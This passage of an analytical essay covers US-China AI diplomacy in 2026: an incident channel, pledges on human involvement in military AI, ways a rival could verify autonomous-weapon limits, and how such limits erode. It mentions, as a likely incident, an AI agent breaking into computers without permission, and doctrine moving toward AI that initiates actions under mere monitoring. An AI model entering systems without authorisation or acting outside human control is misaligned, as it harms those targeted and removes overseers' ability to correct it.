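After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took a more modest step by announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

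Neither text defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, says one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side.

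The channel would suit an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than four days. On the first day, an official could have called the victim's government to say that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel is far too slow for two drone fleets that escalate within 20 seconds, although it might stop the governments from ordering a second round of fighting.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The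 Straits Times.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

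Even Bessent's version would allow a lot of automation. He also phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a president could approve an operation in the morning and let software run every attack in it until evening. It wouldn't cover minor operations, which may include most cyberattacks.

### What another state could check

Arms control has worked best for weapons that are large, few and slow to build. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Building enough extra missiles to matter would have taken years. A software update, by contrast, can change a thousand drones overnight, even just after an inspection.

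Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a drone's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again later. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the program, which an enemy could search for weaknesses. But a matching fingerprint shows only that this drone runs the same software as before, not what the software does or what other drones are running.

Commitments about conduct are easier to check than commitments about software, because the other side can often see the conduct. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, each navy could tell when the other's ships broke the rules. Some similar commitments might work for AI:

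| Commitment | How a rival could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep armed unmanned ships and aircraft out of a named zone | Radar and satellites | What their software may do elsewhere |
| Report serious AI incidents through the channel | The victim knows whether a warning came | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Leave nuclear warning networks alone | Defenders search their own systems | Well-hidden intruders, and proof of who sent them |
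| Keep sealed records and show them after an accident | Investigators compare them with their own radar data | A state that refuses to hand them over |

None of these would stop a state from automating its coordination, but they would reduce the harm if it did and give a nervous rival some evidence that an accident was unintended. Like the nuclear pledges, they would be voluntary, because no body could impose them on states the way an exchange could impose batch auctions on traders.

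### Do limits survive a war?

Critics reply that every such limit erodes under pressure, and they have a strong historical example. Under a protocol of 1936, the United States and other naval powers agreed that submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. To follow the protocol, submarines had to surface and warn their targets, which meant giving up concealment, their main advantage.

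Poison gas is a counterexample. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks in the Second World War, but they didn't use them against each other on the battlefield. Each side could expect the other to retaliate in kind, and gas was unlikely to bring a quick victory. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, against an enemy that couldn't retaliate in kind. Limits seem to last when breaking them gains little or brings prompt punishment, so a limit on speed is less likely to last if speed decides the fight.

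Limits can also weaken in peacetime. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which GAO, the congressional watchdog, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to comply. But the guidelines come from a memo, so they weren't strictly binding.

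The revised targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on also envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A new buying programme, Hegseth's Project Agincourt, may add to the pressure. The project, which is to produce the Autonomous Warfare Command, will choose which systems to expand based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That could expose software that fires at the wrong things or favour whichever system is fastest, depending on how the judges count mistakes.

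The alternatives differ in how quickly a frightened government could abandon them. A minister can remove an approval step with one order, and an officer with the right password can raise the limit of five servers to 500. Spare shelters and disconnected backups would remain in place after such an order. They also make the order less tempting, because a government that expects to survive an attack has less reason to remove its own safeguards.
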